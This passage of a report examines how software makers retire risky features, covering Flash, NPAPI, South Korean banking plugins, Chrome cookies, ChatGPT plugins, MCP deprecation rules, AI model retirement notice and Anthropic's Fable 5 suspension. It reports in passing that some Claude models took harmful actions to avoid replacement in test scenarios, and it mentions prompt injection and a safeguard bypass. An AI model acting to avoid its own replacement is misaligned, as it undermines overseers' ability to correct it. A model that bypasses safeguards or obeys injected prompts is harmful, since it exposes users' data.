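The measure also counts visits to sites with Flash whether or not the visitor needed it. A news site with one Flash advert could count the same as a site that consisted of a Flash game. Some of the fall may therefore have come from advertisers changing formats, and some of the remaining 17% would not have noticed if Flash had disappeared that day.

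The figures do support a more limited claim, that removing Flash would have disrupted many fewer people in 2017 than in 2014. But 17% of Chrome users still visited a Flash site each day in 2017, a larger share than the 15% who used Silverlight, the most popular NPAPI plugin, over a whole month in 2013. This helps explain why Google and Adobe allowed more than three more years before removing Flash.

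### Games and lessons that nobody rebuilt

A replacement technology helps only if someone converts the old material. A shop or a video service had a commercial reason to do so. The author of a free game from 2004 might have lost the original files or given up programming, and many teachers relied on animations whose makers no longer maintained them.

Volunteers and archives saved part of this work. Ruffle, an open-source emulator, reproduces Flash Player's behaviour in the browser through WebAssembly. The Internet Archive began using it in November 2020 to make old Flash games and animations playable. Ruffle is safer than Flash Player because it is new code that runs inside the browser's sandbox, although it does not run every Flash file correctly. Flashpoint, a volunteer project, collects web games to play outside the browser, in some cases with the original player software. Its users still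 run old code, but they choose a game from a collection, and a malicious web page cannot start that code for them.

Rewriting sometimes made more sense for teaching material. PhET, a project at the University of Colorado Boulder, rebuilt many of its Java and Flash science simulations in HTML5, which also made them work on tablets. Neither approach could easily bring back a game that depended on its maker's server once that server was shut down.

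### South Korea's banking software

South Korea kept its ActiveX controls long after it had a replacement for much of what they did. In the 1990s, the United States limited the strength of encryption in browsers sold abroad, so the South Korean government funded its own encryption method, SEED, in 1998. Browsers did not support SEED, so banks supplied it through plugins, mostly ActiveX controls. A 1999 law also set up a system of digital certificates, files that let customers sign transactions. In 2005, a thief robbed a bank customer using a keylogger, a program that records typing, and regulators then also required firewalls and protection against keyloggers.

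The American limits had ended by then, and banks elsewhere used the encryption already in every browser. Kim, Huh and Anderson argued in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (2011) that the extra programs added little security. In a government survey they cite, 98.2% of respondents kept their private key on a hard disk or removable memory, so anyone who copied the file and learned the password could use it. In their own survey, 70% of the 80 people who had banked both in South Korea and abroad preferred the foreign services. These were volunteers interested in the subject, so the exact percentage means little.

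Politicians tried repeatedly to end the arrangement. President Park Geun-hye ordered ActiveX abolished in 2014 after reports that foreigners could not buy a coat worn by a character in a television drama, according to Korea Exposé's *Can Moon Jae-in Really Save S Koreans from ActiveX Hell?*. In 2015 the government dropped the legal requirement to install security programs, and Microsoft released Edge, a new browser without ActiveX.

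Banks kept requiring the programs anyway, and suppliers found another way to connect them to web pages. Yun, Jeong and colleagues, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, describe how the new version works:

1. A script on the bank's page tries to contact a security program on the customer's computer.
2. If nothing answers, the page sends the customer to download and install the program.
3. The program then starts whenever the computer does and waits for requests, acting as a small web server.
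4. The bank's page sends it requests, and it reads files or monitors the keyboard on the page's behalf, outside the browser's sandbox.

This solved the compatibility problem, since customers no longer needed Internet Explorer. But a web page could still use powerful code on the visitor's computer, as with ActiveX. These programs were in one respect worse than browser extensions, because they relied on a label attached to each request to identify the page contacting them, and an attacker who had taken over part of the browser could forge it. With an extension, the browser checks for itself which page is making contact. Some of the programs did not properly check which page was contacting them. Yun and colleagues found 19 vulnerabilities, including one that let attackers record keystrokes through software meant to prevent this. The suppliers fixed all 19, but the design stayed the same. North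 Korean hackers had already used flaws in such programs to attack 61 institutions in 2023.

Lim's *'Plugin' Completely Disappears from Public Websites* gives the official figures on removing plugins. Between 2018 and 2020, the government dealt with 2,727 of the 2,728 public websites in its programme. Among the 500 busiest private sites, the number that needed no plugin rose from 151 to 403. But the programme left out 62 public sites that had no alternative technology or were being rebuilt, and a site could meet the standard by making some security programs optional.

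Yun and colleagues surveyed 400 people and found that 97% of those who used online banking had installed such programs. In a separate check of 48 computers, all but two contained at least one, and the average was nine. Most of the 48 participants were men in their twenties, so the average may not hold for the whole country. Of the 17 leading banks, 11 still required the software to log in. Both sets of results can be right, because plugins can remain on nearly all of a country's computers after nearly all its websites have dropped them, if everyone needs a bank and most banks still require them.

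Palant (2023), in *South Korea's online security dead end*, argues that banks bought the software partly to protect themselves, since a bank that had made its customers install every recommended program could more easily deny blame for a theft. If that is right, better security technology alone would not have replaced the software, because it would not have given banks the same protection from blame. Changing who pays for fraud might have done more. Yun and colleagues think the cost of switching also mattered.

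Phone apps offered a better replacement for the identity check. Parliament voted in May 2020 to end the state certificates' special status, and by the end of June Kakao Bank, an internet-only lender, had 12.54 million users of its own certificate (The Korea Times, 2020). Customers could approve transactions in an app with a fingerprint or a short code, without giving web pages access to their computers. Yet banks' websites kept their old requirements. In September 2025, Asia Economy reported that the government planned to restrict software that banks and public bodies make people install, ten years after the government had stopped requiring it.

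### Third-party cookies in Chrome

Google's attempt to remove third-party cookies failed at an earlier stage. A third-party cookie belongs to a company other than the site the user is visiting, usually an advertising firm, which can use it to recognise the same browser on thousands of sites and build a record of the user's interests. Google planned to replace these cookies in Chrome with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox.

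| Date | What Google did |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Said it would end third-party cookies within two years |
| June 2021 | Postponed the end to 2023 |
| January 2022 | Dropped its first main replacement, FLoC, in favour of another called Topics |
| Mid-2022 | Postponed the end to the second half of 2024 |
| January 2024 | Switched the cookies off for about 30 million users |
| April 2024 | Postponed the end to early 2025, subject to a regulator's approval |
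| July 2024 | Cancelled the removal and promised users a new choice |
| April 2025 | Cancelled the new choice screen |
| October 2025 | Retired most of the replacement tools |

The replacements had to satisfy groups that wanted different things. FLoC sorted people into groups with similar browsing habits, and digital rights campaigners warned that this could worsen discrimination online. Under Topics, Chrome kept a list of the user's interests and shared some of them with advertisers. Fortune (2024) reported that the UK's competition regulator considered Google's plans anticompetitive. Google, which sells advertising, proposed to remove a tool its rivals used and have them rely on one in its own browser.

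Advertisers also had little to gain from switching early. IAPP's *Google ends third-party cookie phaseout plans* recounts that when Google cancelled the removal, it said the change required a lot of work from many companies. Suppose that adopting the new tools would cost an advertising firm $30,000, and that it would lose $100,000 if cookies ended before it was ready. Adopting them early is worth the money only if the firm thinks the chance of removal is above 30%. After several postponements it might put the chance at 20%, which makes waiting cheaper. If most firms make the same calculation, few adopt the tools, and Google has another reason to postpone.

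Google blamed "low levels of adoption" when it retired the Privacy Sandbox tools, according to Engadget's *Google has killed Privacy Sandbox*. EMARKETER's *Marketers relieved to see Google ditch Privacy Sandbox* reported that the head of the advertising industry's technical standards body said advertisers had shown little interest in them. Low adoption is weak evidence that the tools could not have worked, because every advertiser could keep using cookies in Chrome for most of the period.

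A Flash site that moved to HTML5 gained visitors on phones straight away, even if Adobe never retired Flash. An advertising firm that moved to Topics, however, gave up detailed information about individuals in exchange for protection against a removal that might not happen. Waiting for everyone to accept a replacement can therefore give a veto to the people who benefit from the risky capability. The advertisers who had to approve the replacement were not the people being tracked.

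### The end of ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023 and ended them about a year later. A developer described an outside service to ChatGPT in plain language, and the model decided when to send the service a request and then read the reply. Unlike a browser plugin, the code ran on the developer's own servers, so a flaw in it did not directly expose the user's computer. The main risks were that a reply could contain a prompt injection and that a request could carry private details from the conversation to an outsider.

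Users could not start new conversations with plugins after 19 March 2024, and existing plugin conversations stopped on 9 April. The main replacement was GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could also call outside services. OpenAI said that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins and included improvements that users had requested, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them in that form. These reasons are commercial and don't suggest that OpenAI was trying to remove a risk.

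GPTs had full parity with plugins, so they kept the dangerous connection along with the useful one. The move may have reduced the risk slightly by accident. Timms (2026) recalls in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* that users could combine three plugins in one conversation, while each GPT worked separately. Data theft often depends on such combinations, as in the attacks on AI browsers. Timms, whose company sells a tool that connects to ChatGPT, considers the separation a loss and notes that the newer system again allows several connections in one chat.

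That system took shape in 2025, when OpenAI adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. The company added connections to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and then a directory of apps. On 9 July 2026 it replaced the App Directory with a Plugin Directory, bringing back a name it had dropped two years before. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) records that the same release included a desktop app with access to local files and other programs. This gave ChatGPT some of the access that had made browser plugins dangerous.

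OpenAI has added safeguards. Since December 2025, developers have had to submit apps for review before publication, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Timms reports that users can have ChatGPT ask before every action, before changes or only before important ones, though they can also tell it never to ask. Workplace administrators control which connections are available, and OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* adds that each employee must still link an account before using one.

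The connections can also do much more than before. According to Timms, the plugins of 2023 mostly fetched information, while their successors can send emails and create tasks. Zapier, a company that links online services, offered one of the original plugins and now directs its users to an MCP connection that covers more than 9,000 apps and 40,000 actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls full access to such tools "powerful but dangerous" and warns of prompt injection, mistakes that destroy data, and malicious servers that steal it.

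Some of the controls have become easier to pass. Users originally had to turn on developer mode to add a tool server that OpenAI had not reviewed. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, they can now add one from the Plugins page without that mode if they acknowledge a warning and their account or workspace allows it. This has the same weakness as click-to-play, because users have to judge a server whose workings they usually cannot inspect.

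The safeguards probably make each action safer, but the total risk also depends on how many actions ChatGPT takes and how much damage each could do. If the safeguards prevented 80% of harmful actions while the number of actions that could go wrong grew tenfold, the number causing harm would still double. GPTs and later MCP connections also remained vulnerable to prompt injection, as plugins had been. OpenAI seems to have moved the risk into newer tools with better controls, rather than reduced it by ending plugins.

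For some jobs the replacement could still be safer. People once installed plugins to read PDFs, but ChatGPT can now do that itself, so users no longer have to send their documents to a third company. For other jobs, the company could offer a replacement with less access. OpenAI's *Versioonimärkmed* (2026), the company's release notes, announced a calendar plugin in October that can both check a schedule and change it. A read-only version would work equally well for someone who only wants to know when the next meeting starts. An attacker might still get it to reveal the schedule, but could not use it to move or cancel anything.

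## Setting the timetable and granting exceptions

People need time to move to a replacement, and the risk remains while they do. Browser makers handle this by withdrawing a feature in stages, so that most users stop being exposed to it long before the last ones have to give it up. The usual order is:

1. Announce the removal and give a date.
2. Warn the people who still use the feature.
3. Stop new uses.
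4. Turn the feature off by default.
5. Allow temporary exceptions.
6. Delete the code.

Chrome for Developers describes a similar process for Chrome today. Chrome first shows warnings in its developer tools. It then turns the feature off, but users can sometimes turn it back on with a hidden setting, and websites can register for a "deprecation trial" that temporarily restores it on their own pages. Sites could register for such a trial when Chrome 127 removed mutation events, an old way for scripts to detect changes to a page.

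Engineers switch a feature off before deleting it so that they can easily switch it back on if something important breaks. But as long as the code exists, somebody has to maintain it, and attackers can still reach it on any computer where the feature is on.

### NPAPI in Chrome, 2013 to 2015

When Google announced the end of NPAPI plugins, it expected to remove them before the end of 2014. It finished about nine months late.

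| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | Google announces the removal and stops accepting new extensions and apps that use NPAPI in Chrome's store |
| January 2014 | Chrome blocks plugins by default but exempts the most popular ones |
| April 2014 | Chrome for Linux drops NPAPI |
| July 2014 | Chrome makes the block harder to click past |
| November 2014 | Google publishes a revised timetable |
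| January 2015 | The exemption for popular plugins ends |
| April 2015 | Chrome turns NPAPI off by default, with an override for individuals and companies |
| September 2015 | Google removes the override and NPAPI itself |

*The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) gave the revised timetable and new monthly figures for the six most popular plugins. The table shows how far each plugin's share had fallen since the original announcement.

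| Plugin | Fall in use since September 2013 | Chrome users still launching it in October 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 99% | 0.1% |
| Unity | 79% | 1.9% |
| Java | 58% | 3.7% |
| Facebook Video | 50% | 3% |
| Silverlight | 27% | 11% |
| Google Talk | 20% | 7% |

Plugin use was falling, but more slowly than Google had hoped, according to VentureBeat's *Google Chrome will block all Netscape Plugin API plugins in January*. If Google had kept to its first date, about one in nine Chrome users would still have been launching Silverlight every month when Chrome blocked it. Google's own products were at opposite extremes among the six plugins, with Google Earth's almost gone by May 2014 and Google Talk's declining the least.

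Google had said from the start that the date would depend on usage and feedback. That was honest, but it gave suppliers a reason to wait, since slow migration could postpone the deadline. The same incentive contributed to the failure of Google's plan to phase out third-party cookies. The NPAPI retirement probably avoided that outcome because plugins became more awkward to use even as the final date moved. From July 2014, a user who wanted to run a blocked plugin had to right-click a puzzle piece or find a small icon in the address bar. From April 2015, a website could not detect that the plugin was installed unless the user or an administrator had turned on the override.

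Google kept to its revised dates. Chrome 42 turned NPAPI off in April, as Frontend Focus reported at the time, while Safari and Firefox continued to support it. On 8 September, an annoyed user asked where the override had gone in *No more NPAPI support in Google Crome* (the1andonly999, 2015).

Google exempted the most widely used plugins, except those it had already blocked for security reasons. The Chromium Projects told developers there was no process for adding other plugins to the list, so Google didn't have to consider suppliers' requests for special treatment. But a plugin with many users also gives attackers many targets, so the exemption preserved much of the risk along with much of the use. It also didn't help people who badly needed a plugin with few users, unless they or their employer allowed it on their own machines. For XSLT, Google chose exemptions that websites and companies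 have to apply for, which suits rare but important uses better.

Google had planned to stop developers from updating their existing NPAPI extensions in May 2014, then postponed this to September so that developers could keep issuing security fixes. Blocking updates in May would have discouraged developers from relying on NPAPI, but it would also have left users running software with known flaws.

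### Flash and the organisations that missed the date

The Flash timetable was longer and involved more companies. Redmond Channel Partner's *Adobe, Browser Makers Pulling Plug on Flash by 2020* describes their plans as of July 2017, when Safari already turned Flash off by default.

| Browser | Asks permission | Off by default | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Already preferred HTML5 and blocked Flash | Later, no date given | Towards the end of 2020 |
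| Firefox | Every session from the second half of 2018 | 2019 | Early 2020, or the end of 2020 in the version with extended support |
| Edge | Every time from mid to late 2018 | Mid to late 2019 | End of 2020 |
| Internet Explorer | Only after Flash is off by default | Mid to late 2019 | End of 2020 |

Organisations therefore had almost three and a half years' notice. Adobe began blocking Flash content on 12 January 2021, and Chrome 88 removed Flash completely the same month.

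The South African Revenue Service (SARS) knew about the deadline but missed it. It had moved its most used forms, including income tax returns, to HTML5 and planned to convert the rest during 2021. On 18 January SARS (2021) apologised to taxpayers and explained that it had known Adobe would stop supporting Flash but had assumed Flash would keep working.

This was an easy mistake to make, because software usually keeps running without new security fixes after its maker stops supporting it. Microsoft had been clearer in 2017, when it said "users will no longer have any ability to enable or run Flash". Any company planning a withdrawal should give the date the capability will stop working as well as the date support ends.

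A spokesperson told Financial Mail that SARS had converted 44 forms and had six left (*Nothing very flash about Sars's eFiling tech*, 2021). Converting the most-used forms first was sensible, but it shared a weakness with other decisions based on usage counts, because someone who needs a rare form may be legally required to submit it. SARS had also closed its branches because of the pandemic, so these taxpayers couldn't easily file in person. It extended the filing deadline to 15 February.

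On 24 January, SARS released its own web browser, which could still open the Flash forms, according to its *Update on Adobe Flash player issues* (2021). SARS called the browser an interim solution. It let taxpayers meet their legal obligations, but they had to install another program to run software that Adobe no longer fixed. Using it was probably much less dangerous than leaving Flash on in an ordinary browser, as long as people used it only for their taxes.

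### What exceptions buy and how they become permanent

An exception lets a company protect most users without waiting for the slowest ones. Suppose a risky feature is on for 10 million people, of whom 200,000 need it. If the company leaves it on for everyone for a year and then deletes it, the total exposure is 10 million user-years. If the company instead turns it off after three months but lets those 200,000 people keep it for another two years, the total is 2.5 million plus 0.4 million, or 2.9 million user-years. The second plan takes more than twice as long but creates less than a third of the exposure.

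The sum assumes everyone is an equally attractive target. Businesses often hold the exceptions, and an attacker may care more about one company's accounts system than a thousand home computers. The advantage also shrinks if exceptions are easy to get. With 2 million people exempt instead of 200,000, the total rises to 6.5 million.

Exceptions can also cover more than anyone intended. In April 2015, setting any of several Chrome plugin policies switched NPAPI, the old plugin interface, back on. An administrator who had approved one plugin years earlier and forgotten about it might have kept NPAPI running without deciding to.

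Exceptions tend to become permanent because their holders are usually those who find it hardest to move. At each renewal, moving would require all the money and work immediately, while renewing requires almost none and leaves much of the risk with other people. South Korean banks had no legal duty to keep their security programs after 2015, but most of the leading ones still required them years later.

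The best way to keep an exception from lasting indefinitely is to set an end date that takes effect unless somebody acts. Google set the end date for Chrome's NPAPI override before anyone could use it, and extending it would have required a new decision and probably a public explanation. If a company instead has to decide to end each exception, the feature can stay available because nobody makes the decision.

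### How much notice AI companies give

AI companies retire models far more often than browser makers remove features. Most of these retirements have little to do with risk. Anthropic, for instance, says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. The retirements still show how much time customers get to switch models and how well companies follow their own rules.

The notice periods below apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access a model. They come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google Cloud's *Model versions*. The Google example comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

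| Company | Stated notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised or image models; as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months, ending 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending 22 January 2027 |
| Google | On Google Cloud, a date announced once a successor is out | Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Gemini API: 29 days, ending 1 December 2026 |

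A minimum notice period can easily become the usual one. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic gave about six months' notice that it would retire Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. Every retirement it announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. Customers can plan further ahead, though, because Anthropic also gives each current model an earliest possible retirement date, usually about a year after release. Claude Opus 5, for example, will not be retired before 24 July 2027.

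OpenAI promises the longest notice but doesn't always give it. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it listed no such reason for these models. A thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that month described the shutdown as "without required notice".

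Users of the ChatGPT app had received much less notice. After the protests of August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "ample notice" of any future retirement of GPT-4o, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). The company gave 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could keep the model inside their custom GPTs for another seven weeks, until 3 April 2026.

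Google's retirement dates are the hardest to plan around. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, but said the models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. Forty-five days later, it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August, then deprecated it and stopped serving it on the same day, 8 October.

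Google softens the effect by sending requests for a retired model to a newer one. Requests for a retired Claude model return an error instead, so the customer's program may stop, but somebody is likely to notice. With Google's method, the program may keep running while its answers, speed and cost change. A company that uses Gemini to sort insurance claims might not discover for weeks that a different model was making the decisions. Rerouting also doesn't guarantee that old programs work, as Google warned customers moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro that the newer model no longer accepted some of the old settings.

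Rerouting requests to a replacement model is often convenient for an ordinary upgrade. If a company withdraws a model because of a risk, it should at least label the replacement's answers so that customers know which results to check.

OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own data, is closer to the browser sequence. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it. In July it extended the closure to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will not be able to start new training. Models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. At each step OpenAI cut off the customers who relied on the service least, and the number who depended on it could only shrink.

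### Promises to preserve old models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a copy after retiring it. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences, but did not commit to acting on them.

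Anthropic gave several reasons for its promise to preserve model weights. Some users value a particular model, and researchers need old models to compare with new ones. Some Claude models had also taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced in tests with fictional scenarios, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make this less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the promise and knew of no other AI lab that had gone as far.

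Keeping the weights costs little, but it doesn't help a customer whose program has stopped working. Running a model for the public costs much more, and Anthropic estimates the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use that model in Anthropic's app, and others can request API access. Anthropic doesn't promise to do the same for other models in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

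Some developers may be able to keep using an OpenAI model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated computing capacity. This exception is reasonable when the only problem is the cost of running an old model. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model because it was dangerous, ability to pay would be a poor way to decide who should keep it.

### The Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) needed rules for a different problem, because its maintainers can delete a feature from the standard's specification but cannot switch it off in the thousands of programs that may still use it.

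Before 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol had no consistent way to retire features. They removed a feature that let programs send several messages in a batch just one release after adding it. They had deprecated HTTP+SSE, an older method of connecting to servers, without giving a removal date, and users had started to ask when it would go. At a meeting in March 2026, some large companies that used the protocol called endless support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

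The policy that followed, Model Context Protocol's *Spec Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation*, gives every feature one of three states: active, deprecated or removed. Anyone proposing to deprecate a feature must show that something has replaced it, that it carries a risk nobody can fix in place, or that hardly anyone uses it. They must also explain how users can move off it. If they name a replacement, it must be in the official specification by the time the deprecation takes effect, so that users don't have to switch to a feature that is only a draft. Google's plan for NPAPI would have failed this requirement for some uses, since Google acknowledged that web technology was not yet good enough to replace every plugin.

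Users then have at least 12 months from the release that first marks the feature as deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if a flaw has no fix and either attackers are already exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory about it. Even 90 days is a long time to leave a working attack available, though anyone running an MCP server can switch the feature off there sooner.

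The main weakness is that the policy sets no date for removal. The 12 months are a minimum, and a feature disappears only when the maintainers decide to remove it. The policy presents this as a benefit to developers, who will not have to rush to meet a deadline. But it also means that a feature stays if the maintainers do nothing, whereas Chrome's override ended by default. Model Context Protocol (2026) listed no removals under the policy when the July 2026 version of the protocol came out. It is too early to call this a failure, since features deprecated in that release have until at least July 2027.

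The maintainers also have no shared data on use, so they must rely on developers' own accounts to judge whether a feature is rarely used. The policy covers only the protocol, not the tools that companies connect through it. Nwodo (2026), in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, describes how companies add a new version of a tool beside the old one and leave both running, often with no owner or end date for the old one. Nwodo recommends that companies apply the protocol's rules to their own tools.

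### Agents that never see the notice

When a browser plugin stopped working, somebody usually saw an empty box on a page. An AI agent may call a tool thousands of times a day with no person watching, and it has no inbox for a deprecation notice. Pan, in *Deprecating an API When Your Biggest Client Is a Prompt*, explains where an agent's outdated knowledge of an interface can come from:

- **Training data.** The model may have learned the interface from code and articles written a year or more earlier. If the old version appears in far more of them than the new one, the model will tend to use the old one.
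- **Instructions.** A developer may have pasted a description of the interface into the agent's instructions and never looked at it again.
- **Stored documents.** An agent may look things up in a saved copy of the documentation. If the owner refreshes that copy every three months, a six-month notice period allows only two refreshes.

An agent that calls a missing interface may try again, reword the request or guess at a different address, whereas an ordinary program usually fails in the same way every time until someone repairs it. If an old interface received a million requests a day and each failure led to three more attempts, shutting it down would raise the traffic to 4 million requests a day. Pan doesn't measure how often this happens, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible.

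Simple automation can have a milder version of this problem. Make, a company whose customers link online services into automatic workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Someone who had set one up months earlier and forgotten about it would have to read the notice, find the workflow and change the model.

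Companies can publish the warning in a form that software can read. OpenAI now includes a shutdown date in the information that a program can request about each model, so a customer could write a short script that checks the date every day and alerts a person. MCP requires the developers of its leading software kits to mark deprecated features in their code, and encourages them to show a warning whenever a program uses one. But the protocol's messages don't include a warning, so a developer who doesn't use an official kit or read the list of changes gets no notice.

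A clear error message might also help, since the agent will read it. The provider could use it to explain that the interface has closed permanently, which might stop the retries, and to name the replacement. But letting agents switch on their own to any address in an error message would be dangerous, because an attacker who controlled a tool could redirect them with a false notice. It would be safer for agents to stop and report the message to whoever runs them.

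### Signs that a stage is failing

A timetable should change when evidence shows that people are not moving away from the capability being withdrawn. The checklist below gives a sign to look for at each stage and a possible response.

| Stage | Sign that it is failing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Announce | Users ask whether the feature will still work after the date, or schedule their own changes for later | State exactly what will stop, and when |
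| Warn | The heaviest users carry on as before, or say they have heard nothing | Contact them directly, and put warnings where software can read them |
| Stop new uses | New customers or projects still appear in the usage records | Close the route they are using |
| Turn off by default | A large share of users switch the feature back on | Find out what the replacement lacks before going further |
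| Allow exceptions | The number of exceptions stays level, or the same holders keep renewing | Fix a final date and help the remaining holders move |
| Delete the code | Requests for the old feature rise after the shutdown, or users install unofficial ways to keep it | Trace who is sending the requests, and check whether the workaround brings back the risk |

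## Withdrawing a capability in an emergency

A staged withdrawal gives people months to move to alternatives. That is too long if attackers are already using a flaw or soon will be, so the company has to cut the capability first and deal with the consequences afterwards. Browser makers could cut off individual plugins this way years before they dropped plugin support. AI companies can act faster because they usually run their models on their own servers. But when a US government order forced Anthropic to act in June 2026, it had no way to cut off only the users the order covered.

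### Kill bits and plugin blocklists

Microsoft's emergency tool for blocking an ActiveX control was a setting called the kill bit. Windows can store settings for each control under its unique identifying number. Internet Explorer checked these settings before loading a control and refused to load it if the kill bit was set. Microsoft's *Managing ActiveX Control Loading* gives the example of a fictitious company, Contoso, whose control turns out to have a severe flaw. An administrator could block that control by adding one setting to the computer, without affecting any other control.

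Microsoft sent kill bits to its customers in security updates, but users could also set them themselves. In 2005, copy-protection software from some Sony music CDs turned out to hide itself on people's computers. Sony released an ActiveX control to help remove the software, but the control reportedly had security flaws of its own. *Disabling an ActiveX* (Reavey, 2005) reminded Microsoft's customers that they could block the control with a kill bit.

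Kill bits were also useful for old features that nobody wanted to repair. A 2011 flaw affected a web animation method that dated from Internet Explorer 5. Microsoft had already deprecated the method, so it disabled it with a kill bit, as Microsoft's *More information on the December 2011 ActiveX Kill Bits bulletin (MS11-090)* (2011) explains.

The kill bit left the flawed code on the computer and relied on the browser to check for the bit. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described a bug that let a specially written web page make Internet Explorer skip the check. An attacker could then have reached controls that Microsoft thought it had blocked.

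Firefox regularly downloaded a blocklist of dangerous plugins, so Mozilla could block one without issuing a new version of the browser. In July 2015, someone broke into Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company, and published files that revealed unpatched flaws in Flash. Mozilla blocked every existing version of Flash by default on 13 July, although users could still click to run it. Adobe released a fixed version the next day, and Firefox allowed it to run.

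Apple had done much the same to Java in January 2013. Macs checked a list of minimum plugin versions that Apple could update remotely, and Apple set the minimum for Java higher than any existing version. Java applets stopped running in browsers on those Macs until Oracle, which makes Java, released a fix a few days later.

Both blocks applied to particular versions of the plugin, so installing the fixed version ended the block on that computer. Nobody had to negotiate the plugin's return or remember to lift it.

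### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest emergency withdrawal of an AI product so far began three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Sy and Hudgins' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials on 12 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the rest of that day, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the later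 dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 1 pm Eastern Time | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control order from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations |
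| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. American citizens could legally have kept using them. In this report's terms, the government ordered a restriction, but Anthropic carried out a removal because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

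R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why. People could open an account with an email address and a form that did not ask for their nationality. Anthropic could estimate users' locations from their internet connections, but users can disguise their location cheaply, and location would not identify an engineer working in San Francisco as a foreign national. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, argues that Anthropic could have avoided the general suspension if it had been able to keep out foreign nationals and prove that its business customers did too, but adds that this is much harder than it sounds.

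Mythos 5 came back first. *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that more than 100 organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure would get access. The government did not publish how it chose them. Approving access for a short list of known organisations was probably easier than approving access for the general public, even though the organisations' version had fewer safeguards.

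### Two accounts of the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side in a post on X that weekend. He said that a trusted partner had found the bypass and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks said Amodei refused and the government issued the order reluctantly. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites an unnamed official who told Politico that the order came only "after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials thought the company could have avoided the order by engaging more seriously.

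The bypass may not have been the only reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Fixing Fable 5's safeguards would not have settled that concern.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company described the bypass as narrow and said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that a flaw of this size did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. It accepted, however, that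 the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

Both sides say that officials asked for a withdrawal before ordering one, and that Anthropic did not agree to it. They dispute how dangerous the bypass was and how well officials explained it.

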